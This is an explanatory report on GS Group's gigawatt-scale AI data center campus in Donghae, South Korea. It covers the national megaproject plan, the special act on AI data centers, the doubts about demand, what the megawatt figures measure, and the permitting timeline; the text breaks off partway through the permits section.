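# GS Group's AI Data Center Campus in Donghae, South Korea

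## What is being built in Donghae, and by whom?

GS Group, a South Korean energy, construction and retail conglomerate, has begun building a campus of large AI data centers in Donghae, a city on the country's east coast in Gangwon Province. GS plans 2.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in two equal phases and expects to finish the first 100 megawatts (MW) in 2028. It estimates that the facilities will cost 30 trillion won, or up to 120 trillion won (about $90 billion) including chips and memory, according to 장's iNews24 article *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도* (2026).

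Work formally began on Saturday, November 28, 2026, with a ceremony at the site, in the Bukpyeong No. 2 General Industrial Complex. *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공* (배, 2026) puts attendance at about 270. Among those present were President Lee Jae Myung, GS chairman Huh Tae-soo, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, Gangwon's governor Woo Sang-ho and Donghae's mayor Lee Jeong-hak, along with staff of three universities in the province and local residents. *李, '亞 최대' GS 동해 AIDC 착공식 참석* (최, 2026) lists politicians from both main parties, including Huh Young of the president's Democratic Party and Lee Chul-gyu of the opposition People Power Party, whose constituency includes Donghae.

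President Lee called international competition in AI "a silent war at the national level" and promised that the government would put all its capabilities into it, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). 이's *李대통령, 동해 AIDC 착공식서 전폭 지원 약속* (2026) quotes Lee as arguing that a country that moves one step late will chase the others forever, while a country one step ahead can change the game. Lee also said that Gangwon Province's labor and resources had formed the skeleton of South Korea's industrialization, and that he now expected the province to become a center of the AI industry.

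In the speech, Lee said he wanted the investment to strengthen South Korean makers of power and cooling equipment and to benefit small firms and neighborhood shops, as 장 reported in *李대통령 "AI 경쟁, 총성 없는 전쟁"* (2026). He also praised the province and the city for completing the main permits in three months. The reported parts of the speech include no amount of public money and no named subsidy.

Huh said that people should one day visit Donghae to see the future of the AI industry as well as the sunrise. He called the site a starting point for South Korea's rise as a global AI hub and promised jobs, opportunities for local companies and prospects for the region's young people, 장 reported. The equipment makers LS Electric and LG Electronics had set up displays of power and cooling systems for AI data centers. Lee stopped at LG's display and, on hearing that the system used no water, asked the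 company's staff to confirm it. GS has not announced a cooling design for its own buildings.

Accounts differ on what started that day. GS and the province present the ceremony as the start of the whole 1.2 GW first phase. But Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026), citing Seoul Economic Daily, reports that construction began on the 100 MW part, which already has its building and power permits. That part is a twelfth of the first phase and about 4% of the campus.

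The word "first" calls for the same caution. Donghae is the first gigawatt-class data center to start construction under the three megaprojects, the national investment program that Lee announced on June 29 (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). But "gigawatt-class" refers to its planned capacity, and SK Group's AI data center in Ulsan, in the southeast, was already under construction when Lee visited it a week before the Donghae ceremony. The presidential office called the Donghae project Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility, while the Yonhap news agency called it "one of Asia's largest" in The Korea Herald's *Lee attends groundbreaking ceremony for major AI data center in Gangwon* (2026).

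### What an AI data center is, and why its size comes in megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that people use over a network. It holds servers, storage and network equipment, along with the systems that power and cool them. In an AI data center, most of the computing happens on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train AI models, by adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then to run the finished models when users send requests.

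Jeong Jae-heon, the chief executive of SK Telecom, has called older data centers "warehouses for exchanging information" and AI data centers "export factories that produce intelligence", according to the business daily Edaily. Jeong speaks for an industry that wants to build AI data centers, and it is unclear whether South Korea will export much computing. But the factory comparison is a fair description of the machinery. GPUs working on a large training job run near full power for weeks, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat.

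So the electricity supply and cooling limit what such a building can do. Transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid, batteries bridge outages, and cables distribute the current to racks of servers. Pumps, fans and chillers remove the heat. Engineers size each of these parts for a certain number of megawatts. Floor area is a poor measure of capacity because a rack of GPUs can draw many times the power of a rack of ordinary servers, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation.

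A megawatt (MW) measures the rate of energy use, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW. Multiplying that rate by time gives the amount of energy, so a facility that drew a steady 100 MW all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. SK's Ulsan data center was planned to have 60,000 GPUs and a capacity of 100 MW, according to ComSoc Techblog's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center*. That is roughly 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of whatever else the 100 MW covers. The first part of the Donghae campus has the same nominal capacity and could house about as many chips of the same kind, or fewer if GS or its customers install newer ones that draw more power each.

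"Whatever else the 100 MW includes" is a real difficulty, because people in the industry quote two different quantities in megawatts. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment draws. Total facility power is the IT load plus everything the building needs to keep that equipment going, mainly cooling and the losses in transformers and batteries. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

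PUE = total facility power ÷ IT load

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power reached the computers. At a PUE of 1.3, the building needs 30% more power than the computers use. Suppose a company announces a 100 MW data center with a PUE of 1.3. If the 100 MW is IT load, the site needs 130 MW from the grid. If it is total power, only about 77 MW is left for the computers. Confusing the two would throw off an estimate of computing capacity or grid demand by up to 30%.

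Nobody outside GS can yet make the conversion for Donghae, because GS's data center company describes 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW as plan-scale values in its project listing and does not define them as IT load or as power taken from the grid, according to Voltgrid News.

### GS Group and its data center company

GS Group refines oil, generates electricity, constructs buildings and runs shops, and it has been looking for a new source of growth. *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수* (김, 2026) draws on a September regulatory filing by GS and describes the Donghae project as a step beyond refining and power generation into a business that needs some of the same skills. A large part of running an AI data center is delivering a lot of electricity to one place without interruption.

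GS AI Infrastructure, led by chief executive Do Hyun-soo, is in charge of the project. GS Corp., the group's holding company, set it up on June 11, 2026, less than three weeks before the government presented the megaprojects. The company was less than six months old at the groundbreaking and has not completed a data center, so any experience behind the project comes from the other GS companies and outside partners.

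GS Engineering & Construction (GS E&C), the group's builder, has the most obvious role because GS is relying on it for design and construction. It may do more, since 박 (2026), in *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대*, wrote in July that the builder was expanding from contract construction into developing and operating data centers. This matters to GS E&C's shareholders because a developer or operator carries some of the risk that customers do not come, while a contractor earns a fee for the building.

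GS wants to use the liquid-cooling technology of GS Caltex, its oil refiner, according to 장. Liquid carries heat away far better than air does, which matters when GPUs are packed closely in a rack. This is a strategy for using the group's skills, though, and GS has not said that the Donghae buildings will use GS Caltex's products.

Another GS company, GS Donghae Electric Power, runs the Bukpyeong power plant, a 1.19 GW coal-fired station next to the site. Its chief executive, Baek Yoon-hyun, attended the ceremony, as did Hwang Byung-so, who heads the group's energy company GS E&R. On paper, the plant and the first phase of the campus have almost the same capacity. The industry directory Baxtel, in *GS AI Infra*, lists the campus as drawing its power directly from the plant. However, Voltgrid News found no such arrangement in press coverage of the groundbreaking, which identified neither the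 power source nor the supply contract. The plant's role as the campus's supplier therefore seems unconfirmed.

GS intends to build AI data centers elsewhere too, on land it already owns and on new sites. The group is new to this business, so the Donghae campus will also give it experience for those projects.

### The site

South Korea has concentrated its AI infrastructure in and around Seoul. Donghae, whose name means "East Sea," is on the other side of the country, facing that sea. *GS Donghae AI Data Center*, in the industry directory Data Center Map, gives the address as 48-12 Chuam-dong, inside the industrial complex.

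GS has given several reasons for choosing the site. 장 lists power supply, transport access and the chance of getting a large plot. 배, whose article follows the province's account, names the abundant power generation on Gangwon's east coast and the possibility of cooling with seawater.

Electricity looks like the most important of these. According to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026), GS's existing power facilities near the site were running at 30% of capacity when the province, the city and GS signed their agreement in July, because the expansion of the transmission lines was late. A very large customer near the plants would let GS sell more of the electricity it could not send elsewhere, and GS would own both the power station and the customer's building. GS therefore had a reason to prefer Donghae that another developer would not have had,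 though this does not make the site a bad choice for a data center.

Seawater cooling is much further off. GS has so far spoken only of examining the option in future, and the buildings for the first 100 MW are going up without any public commitment to it. In such a system, pumps bring cold seawater to heat exchangers, where it absorbs heat from the building's own cooling circuit, so chillers do less work or none. That would lower the PUE and leave more of the power for computing.

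Reports differ on the size of the site. In July w.media gave it as 231,000 square meters, as do both industry directories. In November 장 gave about 80,000 pyeong, or roughly 264,000 square meters (a pyeong is a traditional Korean unit of about 3.3 square meters). None of these sources explains the difference. The July figure is almost exactly 70,000 pyeong, so the two numbers may be round estimates made at different stages, or GS may have added about 10,000 pyeong of land in between.

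GS's plans for what to build on the land have changed much more. In July the parcel was the site of the whole 2.4 GW campus. By November it was to hold about 700 MW, with the other 500 MW of the first phase on additional land. A comparison with the Ulsan center suggests why. SK planned 100 MW on 36,000 square meters there, or about 2.8 kilowatts per square meter. The November plan for Donghae works out at about 2.7, while the July plan would have needed more than 10, nearly four times the density of Ulsan. Taller buildings can raise the density, so the July plan was not impossible, but the November plan is closer to what SK chose to build. Under the November plan, GS would need much more land than the parcel where work has begun.

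## What national plan does the campus belong to?

The Donghae campus is GS's part of a megaproject for AI data centers, one of three megaprojects that President Lee and the heads of several large companies presented at the presidential office on June 29, 2026. The other two are for semiconductors and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

Theresia puts the cost of the whole program at 1,558 trillion won. Slightly more than half of that, 800 trillion won, would pay for four memory chip factories in the southwest, two for Samsung Electronics and two for SK hynix, according to Bae (2026) in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*. In physical AI, the government wants to have humanoid robots for ten industries on the market in 2028 and to make South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI robots by 2030, Reuters reported.

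The companies are to build the data centers in two stages, with 8.4 GW by 2029 for about 550 trillion won and another 10 GW by 2035. *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) reported a cost of about 1,000 trillion won for the full 18.4 GW, or roughly $650 billion at that day's exchange rate. The program's total of 1,558 trillion won can only include the first stage, since the chip factories and both data center stages would together cost 1,800 trillion won.

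Companies would have to provide nearly all of the 550 trillion won, although some reports describe it as a government investment. The government's entire annual budget is about 728 trillion won. Its 2027 budget bill sets aside 21.3 trillion won for all three megaprojects and other AI spending combined, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). The 18.4 GW is best understood as a total of company plans, which the government supports with faster permits, grid connections and comparatively little money.

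### Who pledged what

SK Group, GS and the internet company Naver account for the whole 18.4 GW. The table combines the pledges that Han listed with the more detailed dates in *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort* (Han, 2026).

| Company | Region | Capacity | Timing as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group, first stage | Daegu and North Gyeongsang (2 GW); Ulsan, the southwest and the central region (1 GW each) | 5 GW | By 2029 |
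| GS Group | Gangwon (Donghae) | 2.4 GW | 1.2 GW by 2028, the rest by 2029 |
| Naver | Central region (Sejong and elsewhere) | 1 GW | 55 MW in the first half of 2027, 200 MW by 2028, 1 GW in the long term |
| SK Group, second stage | None given | 10 GW | By 2035 |

SK is responsible for 15 GW, or 82% of the plan, including everything after 2029. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the first 5 GW would go to regions where the group had already secured power and land, but he did not say this about the other 10 GW. SK estimates that its own data centers will cost about 1,000 trillion won (고, 2026, *SK, '2100조 투자' 승부수···메모리 벨트에 데이터센터 조성(종합)*). Adding GS's estimate of up to 120 trillion won brings the total above 1,100 trillion, excluding Naver's spending, so the science minister's "more than 1,000 trillion" is more accurate than the round number in most headlines.

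The 2029 date for the first stage looks doubtful. Naver described its gigawatt as a long-term goal, and Reuters reported a target of starting construction of the 8.4 GW in the first half of 2028, which would leave less than two years to finish. In June, GS planned to complete all 2.4 GW of its own project by 2029, but by the groundbreaking it aimed to complete only the first 1.2 GW that year, according to 배.

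### Where Donghae fits

The government and GS use "first phase" for different things, which causes confusion in coverage of Donghae. The government's first phase is the 8.4 GW due by 2029 at sites across the country. On the day of the groundbreaking, the science ministry explained that GS's first phase is 1.2 GW at Donghae, half of the company's own plan (박, 2026, *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동…GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽*).

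The campus is one project within the data center megaproject, which is one of the program's three megaprojects. It is the first of the program's gigawatt-scale data centers to start construction. In June, the government counted the campus's full 2.4 GW as part of the program's first phase.

At full size, Donghae would provide 13% of the 18.4 GW and 29% of the 8.4 GW. GS's first phase would provide 6.5% of the 18.4 GW, and the 100 MW that already has permits would provide about 0.5%.

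### Why the government wants so many data centers

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon calls AI data centers "token factories". A token is the small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Bae said that each gigawatt would produce up to 400 trillion tokens, but the figure has no time period, so it can't be compared with demand. He wants every citizen to be able to use AI without worrying about the cost.

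The government also wants the data centers to create a market for South Korean suppliers. These include the chip designers FuriosaAI and DeepX, whose NPUs (processors specialized for AI) could do some of the work of imported GPUs. Officials hope these chips will sell for use in inference (running trained models), and that makers of servers, power equipment and cooling systems will also benefit.

The government's project for public access to computing, though, is separate and far smaller. Construction of the National AI Computing Center began on August 3 in Haenam, in the southwest. The center is due to have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028 and will serve South Korean companies and research institutions. A public-private company led by Samsung SDS is building it, with a confirmed power supply of 40 MW, according to *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026). The megaproject's 18.4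 GW is 460 times that. A shortage of computing among researchers and startups can justify the Haenam center, but it can explain at most a small part of the larger plan.

A second motive is to move investment out of the Seoul area, where the grid is under strain. As well as drawing data centers to other regions, the government is making it harder to build them in the capital region. The climate and energy ministry is raising the pass mark for data centers there from 70 to 75 points in the grid impact assessment, which reviews whether the grid can supply a large new user. Projects already under review will also have to meet the new mark. 이 (2026) reports in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* that the industry called it unfair to single out one kind of business.

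The government's third aim is for South Korea to be the largest AI hub in the Asia-Pacific region by 2030. Chey made a similar case for SK's investments, saying they would turn the country from a consumer of AI into an exporter. Exporting AI could conflict with the promise of cheap computing for citizens, because a chip doing a foreign customer's work is not available to South Koreans. The two aims are compatible only if the companies build enough capacity for both, or if export earnings help pay for domestic use.

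To make the plan possible, climate and energy minister Kim Sung-whan promised more than 8 GW of power for large AI data centers in four parts of the country, including Gangwon. The government also said it would introduce a special electricity tariff for AI data centers and publish the spare capacity at 345-kilovolt substations, where large users can connect to the main grid, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026). The 8 GW roughly matches the plan's first stage, but the ministry made no comparable promise for the 10 GW after it.

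According to Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026), a task force of several ministries first met on July 14 and planned to meet monthly. It covers land, power, finance and other subjects. The science ministry also plans a 2027 competition for data center clusters that would include a large test site for equipment, 배 reported.

### The special act

Before the government presented the megaprojects, the National Assembly had passed a law to speed up such projects. The Special Act on the Promotion of the AI Data Center Industry, approved on May 7, 2026, merged six bills from ruling and opposition lawmakers and takes effect on March 10, 2027. *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) reports that the science ministry published draft rules with the details on November 20 and is taking comments until December 30, with a public hearing on December 9. The numbers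 in the draft could still change.

The act's main change to permits is that a developer will be able to send the science ministry one set of documents for the grid impact assessment, the review of its energy use plan and the building permit, among others. The responsible authorities still make the decisions, but if an authority does not refuse within its legal deadline, the permit counts as granted the next day. The law firm Shin & Kim gives the deadlines as 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 days for the energy use plan.

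As a safeguard on this "timeout" rule, lawmakers added a late requirement that the National AI Strategy Committee, a government body, approve each combined application. Before that, the draft rules give the ministry 7 days to forward the documents, the other authorities 10 days to check whether they are complete, and the ministry 30 days for its own review. After the committee's vote, the authorities begin their normal procedures. The process could take more than half a year if the grid assessment uses all of its 150 days. Donghae's first part got its main permits in about three months without the act, but the province and city badly wanted the project, so the act may help most where local officials are slower or less keen.

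The act exempts AI data centers outside the capital region from the grid impact assessment only if they are below a certain size, which it leaves to the government to set, as Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act* explained in June. Early descriptions of the act had suggested that every AI data center outside the region would be exempt. In September, officials were discussing a limit of up to 100 MW, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC 가르는 '기술기준' 나왔다*. The November draft sets the limit at 50 MW.

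The limit applies to contracted power, the maximum that a customer arranges to draw from the grid, so it covers the whole facility and not only the IT load. Donghae is far too large to qualify, since even its first 100 MW, which has already been through the assessment, is over the limit.

Larger projects would get a fast track instead. The science and climate ministries plan to assess the megaproject sites ahead of other applications, and to drop the non-technical part of the assessment in special zones for AI data centers, according to 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026). This could speed up the assessment of the remaining 2.3 GW at Donghae, but it would not add capacity to a full transmission line.

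The act also lets renewable energy producers sell electricity directly to AI data centers, outside the power market. An earlier version extended this to plants that burn liquefied natural gas (LNG), but lawmakers removed the clause over concerns about the grid and emissions. The provision does not cover coal, so it gives GS no new way to buy electricity from the coal plant beside the Donghae site.

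Most of the public support is for the special zones, which the government can designate only outside the capital region. Companies in a zone would be exempt from several charges, including those for converting forest and farmland, and would get priority for state credit guarantees, according to Bizhankook's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly*. The draft rules would let national and local governments help pay for power and water supplies, roads, energy storage, fast communication lines and the reuse of waste heat. Local governments applying for a zone would have to show, among other things, that the grid can support it and that they have a plan for winning residents' acceptance. Governor Woo already wants Gangwon to be designated a zone.

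To qualify for any of this, a center must devote at least 5 MW to racks of AI chips, or at least 250 kilowatts if those racks account for at least half of the power it uses for computing. The 250-kilowatt threshold is low, since it would supply about 150 GPUs at the Ulsan center's ratio of power to chips. The center must also be designed to use no more than 1.5 times its IT load in total, which the ministry equates to a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.4 in operation.

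Another provision addresses companies that reserve grid capacity and then build nothing. In September, 최 (2026) reported in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* that data centers made up 93% of the power volume in applications for grid assessments. An early draft at the time had no rule against hoarding grid capacity. The November version requires developers to register before starting work and to name a construction date within a year of registering. Developers could still miss that date, and the ministry has said it may propose further legislation.

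Civic groups think the act goes too far. At a forum in April, before the vote, Lee Sun-mi of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy warned that the timeout rule would push authorities to process applications without reviewing them properly. Participants were especially worried about fire safety, since data centers contain large batteries. Kim Chul-hyun, a researcher at the Korea Energy Economics Institute, said the country had enough electricity overall and the real problem was transmission in the capital region, which did not justify excessive privileges elsewhere. He added that society would bear the loss if a data center business failed after using the public grid cheaply. The act sets no minimum for renewable energy and lets the government choose whether to set standards for consulting residents, though the ministry now promises guidelines on consultation in the first half of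 2027.

Ten lawmakers including Chae Hyun-il, of the president's party, have proposed an amendment to tighten the act before it takes effect. Their bill would require large new AI data centers and major expansions to get a separate permit from the local or provincial government, after a consultation with residents. It grew out of complaints in Yeongdeungpo, a district of Seoul with four data centers in operation and nine more on the way. But the bill leaves the definition of "large" to the government, so it could also apply to gigawatt campuses in the provinces. People in the industry warned that the extra permit could become another barrier, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*.

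### Is there demand for 18.4 GW?

The most basic objection to the program is that nobody has shown who would use so much computing. South Korea had at least 325 data centers operating in 2024, with a combined capacity of just over 2 GW, according to 손 (2026), in *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*. The first stage of the plan would add about four times that capacity, and the full plan about nine times. If the existing centers stay open, the country would end up with about ten times its 2024 capacity.

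Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, a climate policy group, told 손 in August that he did not expect domestic demand to surge on this scale. He said SK and GS did not own enough GPUs to fill such centers, so they probably meant to lease the centers to large foreign technology companies. In September, 김 (2026) reported similar worries among experts that demand for most of the projects was unconfirmed. The article's headline, *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부… “수요 절반은 뻥튀기*, includes the claim that half of the demand is inflated.

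The point about GPUs is weaker than it sounds, because many data center companies rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own chips, and the draft rules explicitly recognize such centers. A developer in that business needs tenants but not a stock of GPUs. The 2024 baseline also predates much of the growth in AI use, so a large multiple of it is not absurd in itself, though neither point shows that the tenants exist.

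The government and the companies had made their case at the end of July, when they launched the AIDC Alliance, which is meant to bring together suppliers and users of AI data centers. Han (2026) reported in *Let’s Seize the 3- to 5-Year 'Golden Window'* that they argued the country had a "golden window" of three to five years and described the centers as export factories. Naver expects its need for tokens to rise quickly as it adds AI to its services, and it wants to sell computing to customers in Southeast Asia. These are reasons to expect growth, but they are not a forecast that adds up to 18.4 GW.

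Kim and the industry disagree less than they seem to about who the customers would be. SK is building its Ulsan center with Amazon, and SK Telecom has told regulators that it may fund its projects through partners such as global technology companies. Kim presents serving foreign customers as a hidden purpose, while the industry has openly promised it as an export business. They disagree about whether such a business would benefit South Korea enough to justify the electricity, land and public support, and about who would bear the loss if the foreign customers did not come.

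Building in steps limits that risk to some extent, because the companies can stop if customers do not appear, as GS could after the first 100 MW at Donghae. Transmission lines and substations are harder to scale back, because grid operators have to plan them years ahead for demand that may never arrive.

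## How large is it, and what do the gigawatts measure?

The Donghae campus has a planned capacity of 2.4 GW, but GS appears to have given a location for only 700 MW of it. GS also hasn't explained whether its figures refer to the power the campus will draw from the grid or the power that will reach the computers. The answer changes the estimate of the campus's computing power by about 30%, and possibly by more than 50%.

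### How the 2.4 GW divides up

GS's plan at the groundbreaking, as 장 reported it, breaks down as follows.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Share of the 2.4 GW | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part to open | 100 MW | 4% | Bukpyeong No. 2 complex |
| Rest of the Bukpyeong site | 600 MW | 25% | Bukpyeong No. 2 complex |
| Rest of the first phase | 500 MW | 21% | "Additional land", not identified |
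| Second phase | 1,200 MW | 50% | Not identified |

The 700 MW at Bukpyeong will be split among three zones, according to the newspaper Jaekyung Ilbo, which Voltgrid News cites. Neither outlet gives each zone's capacity. If the zones are roughly equal, each will have about 230 MW, and the 100 MW now under construction will fill less than half of one.

장, Voltgrid News and 배 (whose article follows the province's account) do not name the additional land or the site of the second phase. Earlier reports placed more of the campus at Bukpyeong. 김 reported that GS's regulatory filing of September 15 put the whole 1.2 GW first phase in the industrial complex. Two weeks later, *우상호, 강원 ‘120조 메가프로젝트’ 동해 AI데이터센터 현장 점검..연내 착공 확인* (함, 2026) described the Bukpyeong data center as 2.4 GW in total.

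The filing and the November plan are compatible if the additional land is also inside the complex, which is the simplest explanation. GS could also have moved 500 MW elsewhere in the ten weeks between them. 함 was covering Governor Woo's visit to the site and may have used "Bukpyeong" loosely for the whole project.

Wherever the remaining 1.7 GW goes, it would need about 640,000 square meters at the density planned for the 700 MW, nearly two and a half times the plot where GS has started work. The other 500 MW of the first phase would take up about 190,000 square meters and the second phase about 450,000.

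Taller buildings would reduce this. A data center in Hanam, near Seoul, has ten floors above ground and two below. It has 40 MW of total capacity on 41,919 square meters of floor, according to Macquarie Korea Infrastructure Fund, an investor in it. At the same ratio of power to floor area, 700 MW would need the equivalent of almost three stories covering the entire Bukpyeong plot, and 2.4 GW would need more than nine. AI racks need less floor per megawatt, since Hanam's racks average only about 9 kilowatts each, enough for five or six GPUs at the Ulsan center's ratio. But transformers and cooling equipment still need space in proportion to the power. So 700 MW looks comfortable on the plot, but the full 2.4 GW would be a very tight fit.

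### Grid power or computing power?

Voltgrid News points out that a figure such as 1.2 GW could mean grid intake (the most power the site can draw from outside) or IT load. It could also mean the capacity of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that keep the computers running when the grid fails. UPS capacity is often close to IT load, but it can be higher if the UPS also powers cooling pumps or includes spare units.

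GS AI Infrastructure's project listing leaves the question open, and so does the entry in the directory Data Center Map.

The table below works out both main readings, assuming a PUE of 1.3. GS has not published a PUE for Donghae.

| Published figure | Left for computing, if the figure is grid intake | Needed from the grid, if the figure is IT load |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW (first part) | 77 MW | 130 MW |
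| 700 MW (Bukpyeong) | 540 MW | 910 MW |
| 1.2 GW (first phase) | 920 MW | 1.56 GW |
| 2.4 GW (whole campus) | 1.85 GW | 3.12 GW |

For the whole campus, grid demand is 720 MW higher if the gigawatts measure IT load rather than grid intake. That difference is slightly more than the entire planned capacity at Bukpyeong. The first phase is close in size to the coal plant next door only if its 1.2 GW is grid intake. If the figure is IT load, the first phase would need about 30% more power than the plant can produce.

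### Why a PUE of 1.3 may be too generous

Published figures for two South Korean data centers show a wider gap between total power and IT load than a PUE of 1.3 implies. The Yongin Jukjeon center, south of Seoul, can receive 100 MW and has an IT load of 64 MW, according to Asia Business Daily's *64MW IT Load and 100MW Power Receiving Capacity Secured*. The Hanam center has a total capacity of 40 MW and a target IT load of 25.44 MW. The ratios of total power to IT load are 1.56 and 1.57, respectively.

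Neither center is necessarily unusually wasteful, because PUE is normally an average over a year, while a grid connection has to be large enough for the hottest hours, when the chillers work hardest. Engineers also add capacity for recharging batteries and a safety margin. The special act's draft rules account for this difference by applying their PUE limit of 1.5 to a center's design, not its daily operation.

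If GS's 1.2 GW is grid intake and Donghae resembles Yongin and Hanam, only about 765 MW would be left for computing, instead of 920 MW. GS would need to get at least 800 MW to the computers to meet the act's limit of 1.5. If the 1.2 GW is IT load, a ratio like Yongin's would require a grid connection of almost 1.9 GW.

### Which reading is more likely?

The gigawatts seem more likely to measure power drawn from the grid than IT load, mainly because the climate ministry promised more than 8 GW of power, which fits the 8.4 GW in the first stage of the national plan. If the companies were counting IT load, the first stage would need about 10.9 GW at a PUE of 1.3, and the promise would look far too small. But "more than 8" has no upper limit, and the companies may not all have counted in the same way.

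손, a journalist, also describes the 8.4 GW as the data centers' total power. This is not a technical definition, but it shows how the South Korean press understands the figure.

The cost is weaker evidence of what the gigawatts measure. GS expects to spend 15 trillion won on the first phase, excluding GPUs, or 12.5 billion won per megawatt. Yongin had a total value of 1.3 trillion won, or 13 billion won per megawatt of grid intake and about 20 billion per megawatt of IT load, using Asia Business Daily's figures. GS's estimate is close to Yongin's figure for intake, but the match may be a coincidence. Land near Seoul costs more than land in Donghae, while the equipment for cooling dense racks of GPUs could raise GS's costs.

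The gigawatts may instead measure IT load. GS wants to rent space to large technology companies, and data center landlords often quote IT load because it tells tenants how much equipment they can run. A signed lease might settle the question, but the reports of talks with Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, give no figure in megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026).

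### How many GPUs could it hold?

The Ulsan center's ratio of about 1.67 kilowatts per GPU offers a way to turn megawatts into a rough number of chips. If GS's 1.2 GW is grid intake and the PUE is 1.3, the calculation for the first phase is:

920 MW ÷ 1.67 kW per GPU ≈ 550,000 GPUs

This estimate assumes that customers fill the first phase, use nearly all of its computing power for GPUs, and install chips similar to those planned for Ulsan. It also assumes that Ulsan's 100 MW is IT load, which ComSoc Techblog does not specify. If the 100 MW is grid intake, like the first phase's figure, then the first phase has 12 times Ulsan's capacity and would hold 720,000 GPUs at the same efficiency.

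Figures for the National AI Computing Center in Haenam give a lower estimate. Its 15,000 chips and 40 MW supply work out to about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate GS's first phase would hold 450,000 chips. Part of the Haenam supply may be spare capacity for later expansion, in which case the 450,000 estimate is too low.

The first phase would hold around half a million GPUs and the whole campus around a million, though these estimates have a wide margin of error. They would be about 30% higher if GS's figures turn out to be IT load.

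The actual number of GPUs will depend on which chips the customers buy, and GS had not named a GPU supplier when construction began. With newer chips that each use more power, the campus would hold fewer GPUs but could still do more computing, because new chips usually do more work with the same electricity.

### How it compares with South Korea's existing data centers

South Korea had at least 325 data centers in 2024, with a little over 2 GW between them, according to 손, who compares that total to the output of two nuclear reactors. The average was about 6 MW per center, so GS's first 100 MW would equal about 16 average centers. The first phase would equal nearly 60% of the 2024 national total, and the full campus would exceed that total by almost a fifth.

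These comparisons treat both sets of figures as total power. If GS's figures are for IT load, the campus would draw 3.12 GW at a PUE of 1.3, about one and a half times as much as all of South Korea's data centers combined in 2024.

Some centers are much larger than the average. When Hyundai Engineering & Construction completed the Yongin center in October 2025, it was the country's largest hyperscale data center, meaning one built for very large cloud and internet companies. The first part of Donghae has the same 100 MW figure. If GS is counting grid intake, as the Yongin figure does, the two would be the same size. If GS is counting IT load, the first part of Donghae would have over 50% more power for computing than Yongin. The full Donghae plan is 24 times as large as its first part.

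If it drew 2.4 GW all year, the Donghae campus would add just under 5% to global data center electricity use. Data centers worldwide used about 448 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 51 GW, according to a United Nations University estimate that 손 cites. The campus's actual draw would probably be lower than 2.4 GW, because data centers rarely run at full capacity.

The Donghae campus's share of South Korea's data center capacity will be smaller than the 2024 baseline suggests, because the Yongin data center opened after that count and SK is building another in Ulsan. SK and Naver also plan to add several gigawatts by the time Donghae's second phase could be running.

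## What has been permitted, and when is each part due?

GS has a building permit for the first 100 MW of the Donghae campus and aims to complete that part in the second quarter of 2028. It has not announced a building permit for any of the other 2.3 GW. When construction began in November, GS gave 2029 as the target for the whole 1.2 GW first phase. It had given 2028 in its September filing, and neither GS nor the province explained the change at the groundbreaking.

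### From the announcement to the groundbreaking

When GS presented the project on June 29, it planned to finish 1.2 GW by 2028 and the full 2.4 GW by 2029, Edaily reported.

GS signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Gangwon Province and the city of Donghae on July 6, according to Data Center Map. The MOU is a statement of intent and did not itself permit anything. Governor Woo said companies would concentrate on investing while the province took care of the administration, according to w.media. He promised fast permits for the campus and related projects, and help with water and electricity.

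Three approvals followed the July agreement: the grid impact assessment, a change to the industrial complex's management plan, and the building permit. By September 15, GS had finished the assessment and started on the building permit, 김 reported, citing the company's regulatory filing. When Governor Woo visited the site two weeks later, the province expected to complete the permits by October and see construction start within the year, according to 함. The city issued the building permit in October, Voltgrid News reported. GS briefed residents before work began on November 28, 145 days after the agreement.

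### What each permit covers

The building permit is the clearest of the three. Voltgrid News describes it as a permit for the 100 MW facility. Building permits normally apply to particular buildings, so GS will need more of them as it adds to the campus.

It is less clear how much of the campus the grid impact assessment covers. The assessment is presumably the power permit that Seoul Economic Daily reported for the 100 MW part. But 김 mentions the finished assessment in the same sentence as the 1.2 GW first phase, which could suggest that the whole phase had passed.

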